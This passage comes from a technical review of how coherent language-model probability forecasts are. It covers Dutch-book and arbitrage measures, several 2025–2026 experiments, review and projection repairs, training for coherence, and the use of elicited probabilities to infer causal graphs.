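In a 2025 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Paleka and colleagues moved the testing to real forecasting questions. They took 242 questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold and generated 1,000 more from news articles. GPT-4o combined related questions into sets, with one of ten logical rules applying to each set. Each forecaster answered every question in a separate query.

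Three of the rules involve conditional forecasts. The simplest is the definition of conditional probability:

P(A) × P(B|A) = P(A and B)

In the drought example, 0.30 × 0.50 has to equal 0.15, the model's answer for a drought together with a price spike. Gordon's chemical-industry matrix fails this rule. Starting with growth in plastics and then intervention gives 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045, but the reverse order gives 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02, when both should equal the same joint probability.

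The three-event version is P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B) = P(A and B and C). For a drought, a crop failure and a price spike, that is 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.126. The expected-evidence rule, P(A) = P(A|B) × P(B) + P(A|not-B) × P(not-B), is the total-probability check from the start of this section. It is called that because it also means today's forecast has to equal the average of the forecasts one expects to make after learning whether B happened.

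Real answers rarely satisfy any of these equations exactly, so Paleka and colleagues used two measures of how badly a set of answers fails. The first, the arbitrage metric, is the largest profit a trader could guarantee in a hypothetical market that opens at the forecaster's probabilities. A trader who moves a price from p to q receives log(q) − log(p) if the event happens and log(1 − q) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't. If a forecaster gives an event 0.50 and its opposite 0.60, the profit is about 0.01, and Paleka and colleagues count anything at or above that level as a failure. Because of the logarithms, errors near 0 and 1 produce larger profits. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 for an event and its opposite are also 0.10 away from adding up to 1, but they yield a profit of about 0.057.

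The frequentist metric is based on a hypothetical forecaster with an accurate world model, meaning an internal representation of how parts of the world depend on one another. This forecaster simulates the world a limited number of times and reports how often each event occurs, so its answers violate the equations slightly by chance. The metric divides the language model's actual violation by the standard deviation of these chance violations, scaled so that the result does not depend on the number of simulations.

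The following table applies each rule to the drought example. It also shows how strongly violations, as measured by the arbitrage metric, correlated with the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes. A lower Brier score is better, so a positive correlation means that more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Check | In the drought example | Correlation, market questions | Correlation, news questions |
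|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(D) + P(not-D) = 0.30 + 0.70 = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | two wordings of one question get the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | a 30% price rise is no likelier than a 20% rise | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | P(D and F) = 0.18, no more than P(D) or P(F) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | P(D or F) = 0.37, between 0.30 and 0.55 | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| And plus or | 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.37 + 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
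| Or in two parts | P(D or F) = P(D) + P(F and not-D) = 0.30 + 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Three-event conditional | 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.126 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.325 | 0.20 | −0.11 |

The highest of so many correlations will be partly due to luck, especially with at most fourteen forecasters, several of them the same model with and without written reasoning. But the two rules that multiply conditionals had correlations of at least 0.69 on both sets of questions and under both metrics. Models that are better at one task tend to be better at others, which explains part of this. Even so, error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated with the Brier score at only 0.55 on the market questions and 0.38 on the news questions.

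The expected-evidence check, which tests the law of total probability, predicted accuracy poorly in three of the four comparisons, although it uses conditional probabilities as the conditional check does. One reason may be that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes it, along with the negation and paraphrase checks, as Paleka and colleagues point out. The same forecaster fails the conditional check badly, because it gives a joint probability of 0.50 when its other answers imply 0.50 × 0.50, or 0.25. An analyst with a limited number of queries should therefore use some of them to ask for joint probabilities and not rely on the expected-evidence check alone.

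The failure rates are now out of date. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the conditional check on 41% of the market sets and 66% of the news sets, and it failed even the negation check more than half the time.

### The largest guaranteed profit as a distance

Answers can pass several separate checks and still contradict each other, because the contradiction may involve a combination of events that none of the checks covers. In *Dutch Books for Language Models* (September 2026), Isaiah Andrews and Suproteem Sarkar test all the answers at once with a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly.

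The program begins with a list of every outcome that the events can distinguish. For event i and outcome j, Mᵢⱼ is 1 if the event happens in that outcome and 0 otherwise. The model's stated probability is pᵢ, and the bettor's stake is bᵢ, which is negative for a bet against the event. The program looks for the stakes that

maximize t, subject to Σᵢ bᵢ × (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ≥ t for every outcome j, and Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

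Here t is the bettor's profit in the worst outcome, and the last condition prevents the bettor from increasing t just by betting more. The maximum t is zero exactly when the answers are coherent.

The guaranteed profit also equals the largest change that any single answer needs to reach the nearest coherent set. Suppose a model gives 0.15 for a drought with a price spike, 0.175 for a price spike without a drought, and 0.40 for a price spike. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.075 too low. A bettor who puts a third of the stake on each event earns 0.075 / 3 = 0.025 whatever happens. Making the answers coherent with the smallest possible changes also moves each one by 0.025, to 0.175, 0.20 and 0.375.

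The proof treats the bets as a game in which the bettor chooses stakes and an opponent chooses the outcome. The opponent gains nothing by choosing a probability distribution over outcomes instead, because the average profit under a distribution can't be lower than the profit in the worst outcome. By the minimax theorem, the profit the bettor can guarantee is the same if the opponent chooses first. Once the distribution is fixed, the bettor does best by putting the whole stake on the event whose stated probability is furthest from its probability under that distribution, and the profit is that gap. The opponent therefore picks the distribution that makes the largest gap as small as possible, and the bettor's guaranteed profit equals that gap. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) credits this equivalence to earlier formal work on measuring incoherence, including a 2015 paper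 by De Bona and Finger.

Andrews and Sarkar asked only about unconditional events. A program for conditional forecasts could use called-off bets like those in the table above, but it would give little weight to unlikely conditions. If a drought has a 2% chance, a conditional forecast that is wrong by 0.50 adds at most 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.01 to the guaranteed profit, because the bet is nearly always called off. An analyst interested in causal assumptions about rare events should check the gap in each conditional forecast separately.

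### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

In the experiment, a model saw a stock's previous 60 daily returns, usually without the stock's name, and gave probabilities for the next day's return. This was done for 100 stock-days drawn from August to December 2025. Three cut-off points divided the possible returns into four ranges. The questions covered all 14 events that combine one, two or three of these ranges, such as the return falling in either of the two middle ones. The model received each question in a fresh session and was asked to answer to four decimal places.

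GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, had the lowest average guaranteed profit of the 15 models, at 0.0021 per unit staked. Its answers were typically about 0.2 percentage points from the nearest coherent set. That is small, but rounding could produce at most 0.00005. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest average, at 0.1994. Errors that large could completely hide the 0.21 gap between the two views about grain hoarding, though errors like GPT-OSS-120B's would hardly affect it.

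The models differed by a factor of about a hundred in coherence but very little in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. The coherence and accuracy rankings still largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. General capability doesn't seem to explain the order, since GPT-OSS-120B was more coherent than all the much newer models in the panel, including Claude Fable 5. Andrews and Sarkar used each provider's default reasoning setting, so some of the spread may reflect differences in how long the models reasoned before answering.

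Andrews and Sarkar ran their remaining experiments on GPT-OSS-120B alone. When they showed the model two stocks and added 16 questions about both at once, the average profit rose by 0.0024, more than the model's entire score in the basic test. Extra questions can never lower this measure, so they also compared sets of equal size. In one kind of set, four joint probabilities should add up to one of the single-stock probabilities. In the other, the joint probabilities were spread out so that they didn't form a complete sum. The sets with the complete sum were less coherent, by 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days. This is a reason for caution when inferring a causal graph, because the graph depends on such links between events.

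Andrews and Sarkar tested the effect of irrelevant remarks by adding one of seven notes from the person asking, such as that they had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of the notes made the answers significantly less coherent. The worst, in which the person expressed optimism or said that their gut feeling was "around 70%", increased incoherence by about a factor of ten. A note that carried information could reasonably change a forecast, but a coherent forecaster would then change the related forecasts to match.

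By contrast, asking about all 14 events in one query almost eliminated incoherence, and what remained was about the size of rounding errors. Asking about an event and its opposite together also reduced incoherence, while pairing events without such a close logical relation increased it.

Repeating the questions helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that this model's incoherence comes from a small number of random samples. With many samples and a strong prior, the Bayesian Sampler would produce the same pull towards one half with little variation, but this would abandon its original explanation for the pull, which was the small number of samples.

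Andrews and Sarkar's worked example suggests a simpler cause. The model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to the two middle ranges and 0.8167 to a return in either of them. These probabilities equal 24, 23 and 49 out of 60, and the prompt listed 60 days. The model seems to have counted past days separately for each question and miscounted at least once, since 24 and 23 add up to 47, not 49. Two other experiments fit this explanation. The model's answers became more coherent when it was given the correct counts and much less coherent when it was told to count the days itself. If miscounting is the main cause, these results show more about the model's arithmetic than about conflicting views of the market, and they may not carry over to questions about droughts, where there is nothing to count.

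### Separate conversations and single conversations

Filbry and colleagues tested the coherence of three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma-4-31B and the older Qwen-2.5-32B, on political, economic and technological questions from ForecastBench. They used 30 scenarios, ten for each of three rules. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, a broader event must be at least as likely as a narrower one it includes, and two wordings of the same question must get the same answer.

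Across separate conversations, almost every model's answers broke almost every rule in more than half of the scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not. It also gave Russia an 80% chance of controlling at least 75% of the Donbas region, but only a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of it. Within one conversation, where the model's earlier answers were in its context, violations fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini and to a single scenario for Gemma.

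Any deviation, however small, counts as a violation in this test. A few of the paired wordings are also not quite equivalent. A court can "block" a rule temporarily without "striking it down", so a forecaster could sensibly give those two questions different answers. These two issues don't explain errors as large as the Taiwan one.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no "persistent common representation" that links separate conversations. On this reading, there is no single distribution to recover. Each isolated answer is a separate estimate, and answers within a conversation are coherent only because the model can calculate later ones from earlier ones. For example, a model that has just written 35% for a blockade can subtract to get the chance of no blockade.

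The other possibility is that the model has enough stable knowledge to work out the same distribution each time, but does so only when a prompt mentions the related events together. For example, it may use what it has learned about droughts when a question mentions both droughts and food prices, but not when a question mentions only food prices.

The existing experiments can't easily separate these readings because the tasks are too simple. Four ranges of returns have only three independent probabilities, and all 14 answers in the stock experiment follow from those three by addition. A better test would ask for a whole set of related forecasts in many fresh sessions, in a different order each time. Each set will be coherent under either reading, but the sets will also agree with one another if the model rebuilds one distribution from stable knowledge. If it only makes later answers consistent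 with earlier ones, each set will depend on whatever answer came first.

GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers when asked the same question repeatedly, but its answers to different questions didn't fit a single probability distribution. This looks more like a collection of separate response patterns than one hidden distribution with noise added, although the model could also produce this result by repeating the same counting error.

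Dragonevskiy offers a reason why training could produce such habits. Suppose half the authors in the training text assert a claim and half deny it, and the two groups tend to write in different styles. Those who assert the claim write 70% of the text in one style and 30% in the other. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.70 when a question resembles the first style and 0.30 when it resembles the second. Its answers are coherent within each style, but a bettor can buy bets on the claim at 0.30 and sell them at 0.70. A larger model or more text of the same kind would not help, because the model already predicts the text as well as possible.

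This argument covers only training to predict text, and later training could weaken the effect, but Dragonevskiy found signs of it in four small instruction-tuned models. Betting on the same claim in a Russian yes-or-no question and an English true-or-false question earned a guaranteed average of 0.02 to 0.15 per unit staked, although most of the models' answers within one format were close to coherent. In the drought example, the effect would mean that a question phrased like a farming bulletin and one phrased like a trader's note could draw on different causal stories, each coherent.

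Forecasts should be collected in separate sessions to test whether a model has one distribution. A single session shows what the model can put together when it sees the related events at once. An analyst who wants a causal graph should collect forecasts both ways, because the model may have inferred a link that appears only in the single-session answers from seeing the two events listed together in the prompt.

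### Combining answers from several models

AI systems increasingly divide a task among several models, which can make the combined answers incoherent even when each model is coherent. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example in which four models each estimated the chance that a different sector would produce the largest American AI start-up IPO of 2026. The sectors covered every possibility and didn't overlap, so the probabilities should have added up to 1. They added up to 2.50 because each model was given only its own sector.

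Kotawala then measured the problem on 1,876 sets of related questions. Four mid-sized models each answered every question in a set, and Kotawala adjusted each model's answers to make them coherent. The final forecast took each answer from a randomly chosen model, so any incoherence came from the mixing. The forecast was incoherent in 33% of the sets about two events both happening and in 94% of the sets that listed all possible outcomes. With stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, 98% of the sets that listed all outcomes were still incoherent, but the average distance from a coherent forecast fell by 39%.

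Disagreement between models explained only part of the incoherence. When Kotawala replaced the four models with four separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5, between 22% and 60% of the incoherence remained, depending on the type of question. Incoherence also remained when the models always chose their most probable next token, which removes random sampling. This result and the repeated answers from GPT-OSS-120B make sampling noise an unlikely explanation for most of the incoherence in recent models.

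Showing the models the related questions helped here too. On 20 sets where the problem was severe, Kotawala told the models which other outcomes were possible, that the probabilities had to add up to 1, and what the other models had answered. The average distance fell from 0.52 to 0.30, but no set's distance reached zero.

Kotawala proves that combining coherent answers from different models is certain to give a coherent result only if no logical constraint links the questions the models answer. The tables of a Bayesian network meet that condition because each can hold any valid probabilities, whatever the other tables contain. An analyst could therefore take P(D) from one model and P(F|D) from another and always get a valid distribution. But that distribution might imply causal assumptions that neither model's own answers support, and no coherence check on those numbers would detect this.

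### Coherence without accuracy or causal knowledge

Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is coherent. Extreme answers make coherence easy, because probabilities of zero and one are coherent whenever the answers are logically consistent. In Dragonevskiy's tests, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters had almost no incoherence within a single format, but it was also nearly certain about most of its answers, including many about invented people and objects. The correlations between coherence and accuracy across groups of models don't show that a particular coherent forecast is good. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more coherent, its accuracy did not reliably improve.

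Coherence is even weaker evidence about causes. A forecaster with a century of records for the farming region could look up how often droughts, crop failures and price spikes occurred together. If those frequencies matched the eight probabilities in the drought example, the forecaster would pass every check in this section without having any opinion about what causes what. Someone who believed in the reversed chain, from prices to harvests to drought, could pass with the same eight numbers.

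A forecaster that fails the checks may still have causal knowledge. The estimates in Gordon's matrix fail them but are sensible as claims about causes. A language model may likewise have learned how a drought raises food prices and still give four answers that don't fit together, because it wrongly treated one question as being about causes or multiplied incorrectly.

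## Implausible implications of coherent forecasts, and their repair

A set of forecasts can pass every test of coherence and still describe a world that nobody would believe in. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* gives an example. An AI forecaster puts the chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine at 8%, and the chance that it invades Austria at 7%. Austria is one of those countries, so the second number must not exceed the first, and it doesn't. No Dutch book exists against the pair. But every invasion of Austria is also an invasion of a European country other than Ukraine, so the joint probability of the two events is simply 7%, and

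P(Austria | any such country) = 0.07 / 0.08 = 0.875

These forecasts imply that if Russia invades another European country, there is a seven in eight chance that Austria is among the targets. They put the overall chance of an invasion that doesn't include Austria at only 1%, even though Finland, Estonia and Latvia border Russia and Austria does not.

### Conditionals that nobody asked for

The same division works whenever one event includes another. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.325 to food prices rising at least 20%, and 0.31 to their rising at least 30%. The smaller rise is more likely, as it should be, but these forecasts imply that about 95% of rises that reach 20% also reach 30%. The same applies to deadlines. If an event has a 20% chance of happening by the end of June and a 21% chance by the end of December, its chance of happening in the second half of the year, given that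 it didn't happen in the first, is 0.01 / 0.80, or about 1%. That makes sense for a law that parliament votes on in May, but it would be strange for an earthquake.

When neither event includes the other, their separate probabilities constrain the conditional probability much less. If a drought (D) has a 0.30 chance and a price spike (S) has a 0.325 chance, P(S|D) could be anything from 0 to 1, so the analyst also has to ask for the joint probability.

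One strange conditional probability can force others. If the same forecaster gives an invasion of Estonia 3%, the probabilities for Estonia and Austria add up to 10%, but the broader event that includes both has a probability of only 8%. The probability that both are invaded must then be at least 2%, so the probability of an invasion of Austria given an invasion of Estonia must be at least two thirds.

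Implied conditionals can help reveal a model's unstated assumptions. The questions contain no "if", so the model can't misread them as questions about what one event would cause, and it is asked about each event separately. However, the implied number may not reflect any assumption. In the Bayesian Sampler, the theory that explained incoherent answers by a pull towards one half, small probabilities come out too high. With N = 14 and β = 1, a forecaster whose underlying probabilities are 2% for any invasion and 0.01% for Austria would answer 8% and 6%. Those answers imply a conditional of about 0.78 because the small probabilities were inflated, not because the forecaster has odd beliefs about Austria.

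The analyst can separate the two cases by asking how likely Austria is to be among the targets if Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine. An answer near 85% would mean that the model holds the strange view. An answer of 1% would make the three forecasts incoherent, since 0.08 × 0.01 is 0.0008, not 0.07. An implausible implication is therefore often an incoherence that more questions would expose.

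### FutureSearch's review step

In 2026 FutureSearch added a step to its forecasting product to find implausible implications and revise the forecasts behind them. In the Austria example, this step would raise the 8% a little and cut the 7% a lot. Anyone who thinks Austria would be a target in at most one such invasion in twenty can't keep the 7%, because the chance of an invasion would then have to be at least 0.07 / 0.05, or 140%.

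FutureSearch tested the step on nine AI agents, each of which used a recent model and read dozens of web pages before forecasting. They all answered the same 1,430 yes-or-no questions. The outcomes were already known, but the agents could search only a frozen copy of the web from before each outcome. A reviewing model then went through each agent's forecasts in date order, grouped related questions into themes, formed a view of each theme and changed the forecasts that didn't fit it. At each date, it could use only questions that the agent could already have seen.

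FutureSearch measures how inconsistent an agent's view of the world was by dividing the total change by the number of questions. If the reviewer moved the Austria pair to 9% and 1%, the total change would be 7 percentage points, or 3.5 points per question. The agent built on Claude Opus 5 needed the least revision, 0.96 points per question, and was the most accurate. The one built on Claude Sonnet 5 needed the most, 2.04 points, and was the least accurate. Across all nine agents, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. Without using any outcomes, the measure separated 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, compared with 22 for the Brier score.

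Revision improved every agent's Brier score, by between 0.0003 and 0.0031, and four of the nine gains were statistically significant. The gains are small, but 0.003 is about the gap between second and fourth place. Most questions had no related questions, so revision did not change their forecasts. Among the forecasts that did change, the average gain was 0.0048.

### The reviewer's own assumptions

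These results show that the revisions carry some information about the world. It is less clear whether they measure consistency, because what counts as absurd depends on the reviewing model. For example, a forecaster who expects merchants to hoard grain might put the probability of a price spike at 0.65 with a drought and 0.19 without one. A reviewer that assumes droughts affect prices only through the harvest would change these to 0.50 and 0.25. The measure would then record an average change of 10.5 points per question, even though the original forecasts were consistent and the reviewer only disagreed about causes.

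The correlation with accuracy could also arise if the reviewer is simply a good forecaster. The amount by which it changes an agent's forecasts would then be roughly the agent's distance from a good forecaster, which would track accuracy even if the reviewer looked at each question alone. Moving towards a good second opinion would also improve the scores, especially those of weak agents. FutureSearch found that the agents with the most revised forecasts gained the most, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. It reads this as a sign that they had more inconsistencies to fix, but a good second opinion would produce the same pattern.

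The sample is also small, and several of the nine agents share an underlying model. A reviewer might favour agents that reason as it does, but this can't fully explain the ranking, because Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 come from the same company and finished at opposite ends. One useful experiment would have the same reviewer revise each forecast without seeing any related questions. Another would have reviewers from different companies rank the same agents. If the ranking stayed the same with different reviewers but disappeared when the reviewer saw only one question at a time, there would be much stronger evidence that it measures consistency.

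### Projection onto the coherent set

Projection can repair only incoherent forecasts, but it requires no opinion about the world. It replaces a set of forecasts with the nearest coherent set, usually the one with the smallest sum of squared changes. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, illustrate it with a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Winning by at least 5% can't be more likely than winning by at least 1%, so projection moves both probabilities to 45%.

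This repair comes with a guarantee. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that for any incoherent set of forecasts there is a coherent set with a lower total penalty whatever happens. The result holds for the Brier score and for every other proper scoring rule, meaning one under which forecasters do best on average by giving their honest probabilities. In the election example, the sum of the two squared errors changes as follows:

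| Outcome | Before (40%, 50%) | After (45%, 45%) |
|---|---|---|
| wins by 5% or more | 0.610 | 0.605 |
| wins by 1% to 5% | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| wins by less than 1%, or loses | 0.410 | 0.405 |

The proof for the Brier score uses the same solid of coherent forecasts as de Finetti's theorem, with the possible outcomes at its corners. The total penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the corner for the outcome that occurs. Moving a forecast from outside the solid to the nearest point on its surface brings it closer to every corner. The total penalty falls by at least the square of the distance moved, which here is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005.

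The guarantee applies to the total score, not to each forecast. If the true probabilities in the example were 40% and 30%, projection would make the first forecast, which was exactly right, less accurate and the second more accurate. The guarantee also applies only to proper scores. When Dragonevskiy projected the answers of a small Qwen model, the share of statements it judged correctly rose from 53% to 61% when statements were paired with their negations, but fell from 50% to 47% when they were paired with paraphrases.

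Projection can be hard to compute for many events, because the number of possible outcomes can double with each added event. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, which deals with forecasts from human judges, avoids this by repairing small groups of related events in turn. The total Brier score improves whichever events occur, even if the procedure stops early.

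Projection leaves the Austria forecasts at 8% and 7% because they are already coherent, and the theorem of Predd and colleagues also shows that no other pair could be better in every outcome. Moving to 9% and 1% lowers the total penalty from 0.011 to 0.008 if Russia invades nobody, and from 0.851 to 0.828 if it invades a country other than Austria. If it does invade Austria, the penalty rises from 1.711 to 1.808. The change is worthwhile only if an invasion of Austria is unlikely enough, and judging that requires a belief about Russia and Austria that probability theory can't supply.

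### Repairing forecasts with the reasoning behind them

Projection treats every forecast as equally trustworthy. Yuan and colleagues wanted a repair that took into account which of two conflicting forecasts had better support, so they used the reasoning that the forecaster wrote for each question. Their forecaster was OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with web search, and the questions came from ForecastBench. For each question, another model wrote related ones of up to three kinds: the opposite event, whose probability must add up to 1 with the original's; a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, so their probabilities must add up to 1; and a chain of ever broader events, along which probabilities must never fall.

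A smaller Qwen model then received all the questions in a group, about seven on average, together with GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning, and produced a revised probability for each question. Yuan and colleagues trained it to forecast accurately, respect the constraints and stay close to the original forecasts, with roughly equal weight on each. They took its answers from the token probabilities of "yes" and "no". Wagner and Abend's objection to such probabilities largely doesn't apply here, because the training scored them directly against outcomes.

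On 1,587 later questions, the Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and violations of the three constraints fell by 82% to 90%. The next table, which combines the two constraints on sums, compares these results with those of simpler methods and of versions of the model that each lacked one ingredient.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Violations of sums | Violations of chains |
|---|---|---|---|
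| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Without written reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Without related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Without the training penalty for violations | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 given the constraints and forecasts, without the reasoning | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

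Without the written reasoning, the trained model gained about as much accuracy as plain projection. So once the numbers are coherent, they seem to offer little more, and the reasoning must contain something they lack, perhaps information about how the events relate. For example, the reasoning behind a forecast of 0.325 for a price spike may explain that prices will follow the harvest. A reader couldn't learn this from the number alone, and it would help them see which other forecasts should change with it.

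The version without related questions makes this conclusion doubtful. It used ten separate forecasts of the same question, with their reasoning, and no information about any other event. It improved accuracy by 8.9%, a gain statistically indistinguishable from the full method's. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from reweighing the evidence on a single question. This also supports the suspicion that FutureSearch's reviewer works partly as a second forecaster. The related questions did improve coherence, but the constraints between them were purely logical, and a careful reader could find those in the wording of the questions.

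A more direct test would give the model the reasoning for the related questions but not for the question it has to revise. If reasoning about next year's rainfall improved the forecast of food prices, that reasoning would clearly contain information about the link between the two. The constraints would also have to go beyond logic. The Austria example would need such "soft" constraints, which Yuan and colleagues leave to later work. Even then, the written reasoning might not match the process that produced the forecast.

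### Training for coherence

Developers can also train the model to be coherent. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using the Dutch book as a training signal. The developer makes up events whose logical relations are known, asks the model for their probabilities, and trains it to reduce the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against its answers. This method needs no human ratings, but Andrews stresses that even perfectly coherent probabilities "could be arbitrary" and that other training signals remain essential.

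In one of Dragonevskiy's experiments, a small Qwen model was trained on true and false statements, with an added penalty equal to the profit of the best simple bettor. Its answers about statements and their negations became almost perfectly coherent, but in two of the four training runs they stopped tracking the truth. Collapsed models either gave every statement a probability of 50% or gave extreme answers that were consistent with one another but often wrong. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, warn of such degenerate solutions in general and advise combining any reward for consistency with ordinary training. To prevent collapse, Dragonevskiy also scored the model's probabilities for statements known to be true or false, and eight of ten runs then met the stability test.

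Training can also change a model's coherence without targeting it. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the outcomes of forecasting questions. On the ten checks of Paleka and colleagues, the guaranteed profit fell by 15% overall and by 75% on the check for two events both happening, but the model did worse on the negation check.

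### The cost for diagnosis

Making forecasts more coherent helps the people who rely on them but makes the forecasts harder to interpret. Coherent answers from separate sessions are evidence of one underlying model of the world only because a patchwork of unrelated habits would be unlikely to produce them. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a forecaster has one underlying model. Such a forecaster would pass a set of coherence tests 80% of the time, and a patchwork would pass 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises the analyst's estimate from 30% to 77%. If training on similar tests has raised the patchwork's pass rate to 70%, a pass raises the estimate only to 33%. After projection, every forecaster passes, so a pass leaves the estimate at 30%.

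Training might also create the unified model that the tests are meant to detect. An analyst could check this with rules and wordings that were not used in the training. In Dragonevskiy's later experiment, training on negations and question formats also made the model more coherent on chains of comparisons (if A is higher than B and B is higher than C, then A is higher than C), which were not in that training. This is mild evidence that the model learned something more general than the patterns it was trained on. But Andrews recommends testing coherence within one assigned role at a time, such as that of a weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. A model trained for coherence within one role at a time could learn a separate coherent account for each role.

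A review step that uses past answers causes a more practical problem. *World Modeling*, FutureSearch's product documentation, explains that the step is on by default and draws on a customer's earlier forecasts and on forecasts that other customers have published. It advises turning the step off when running the same question several times, because otherwise "later runs are pulled toward earlier ones." An analyst who left it on would find the answers consistent across sessions, and might conclude that the model had a settled view when the consistency came from the review step.

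The original forecasts are evidence of the model's own assumptions, while the revised ones show the assumptions of the product as a whole. Each difference between the two records the reviewer's belief about how two events are connected.

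## Inferring a causal graph from the elicited probabilities

Statisticians infer causal graphs from data using methods known as causal discovery. With enough records of droughts, harvests and food prices, they can look for patterns such as screening off and work out which graphs could have produced them. An analyst can apply the same methods to a language model by using its stated probabilities in place of observed frequencies. The resulting graph describes what the model assumes about the region, whether or not those assumptions are true.

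The analyst chooses the events, asks the model for enough probabilities to determine the joint distribution, checks which events are independent once others are known, and draws every graph that implies exactly those independences. The forecasts must be at least roughly coherent, because otherwise there is no joint distribution to analyse.

### How many probabilities to ask for

A set of n yes-or-no events can turn out in 2ⁿ ways. The probabilities of these outcomes add up to 1, so 2ⁿ − 1 numbers fix the joint distribution. For a drought (D), a crop failure (F) and a price spike (S), the seven numbers could be P(D), P(F|D), P(F|not-D), and the chance of a price spike in each of the four combinations of drought and crop failure. The chain D → F → S needed only five numbers because, in it, a drought makes no difference to the chance of a price spike once we know whether the crop failed. The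 analyst now wants to test that assumption.

| Events | Numbers that fix the distribution | Single events and pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 31 | 15 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 55 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 210 |

With five wordings and ten runs of each, just ten events require more than 51,000 queries. The questions also become very odd, such as how likely a price spike is given a drought, a good harvest, an export ban and six other conditions. Cohrs, Varando and colleagues (2024) remark in *Large Language Models for Constrained-Based Causal Discovery* that questions with many conditions turn into "mental gymnastics" even for an expert.

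Asking only about single events and pairs requires far fewer forecasts, but it doesn't determine the full joint distribution. In the drought example, the six numbers are consistent with any probability from 0.105 to 0.15 that all three events happen. At the lower end, prices spike in 58% of crop failures with a drought and in all crop failures without one. At the upper end, the figures are 83% and 36%. At 0.126, both are 70%, as the chain requires. The single and pairwise probabilities therefore can't establish that F screens off D from S.

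Pairwise probabilities are enough to choose the links in the graph if the analyst assumes that every event has at most one direct cause. A standard method then calculates the mutual information of each pair and keeps the strongest links that don't form a loop. Here it would keep D–F (0.19 bits) and F–S (0.15 bits) and drop D–S (0.04 bits). But by making this assumption, the analyst rules out a second path from drought to prices without checking for one.

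### Looking for a second path

Pairwise forecasts can still show that the chain is wrong. If F screens off D from S, the other answers imply that P(S|D) is 0.50. Suppose the model answers 0.60. It may be assuming a second path from drought to prices, such as merchants hoarding grain. Small errors in its answers could also explain the gap. If the true values behind the answers are 0.64 for P(F|D), 0.74 for P(S|F) and 0.24 for P(S|not-F), the chain implies that P(S|D) is 0.64 × 0.74 + 0.36 × 0.24 = 0.56, and each of the four answers is off by only 0.04.

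The analyst can ask the model for the chance of a price spike in all four combinations of drought and crop failure. If the model assumes hoarding, a drought should raise the chance of a price spike even when the harvest is good. If the model assumes the chain, a drought should make no difference to that chance, whether the harvest is good or bad.

### Whether 0.70 and 0.76 are different

Elicited probabilities will almost never be exactly equal. Suppose the model gives 0.70 for P(S|F,D) and 0.76 for P(S|F,not-D). With historical data, an analyst could use the sample size to test whether a gap of 0.06 could arise by chance. A stated probability has no sample size, so the analyst has to estimate how much the model's answers vary.

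If each figure is the average of ten answers with a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error of the gap is √(2 × 0.10² / 10) = 0.045. The gap is 1.3 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. Bringing it to two standard errors would take 23 answers to each question, or 89 if the standard deviation is 0.20. Variation of this size is realistic. In *Eliciting associations between clinical variables from LLMs via comparison questions across populations*, Kabus, Kordtomeikel and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-120B for the correlations between many pairs of medical measurements, 50 times for each pair. The standard deviation across the answers for a pair was typically between 0.1 and 0.3, on a scale from −1 to 1.

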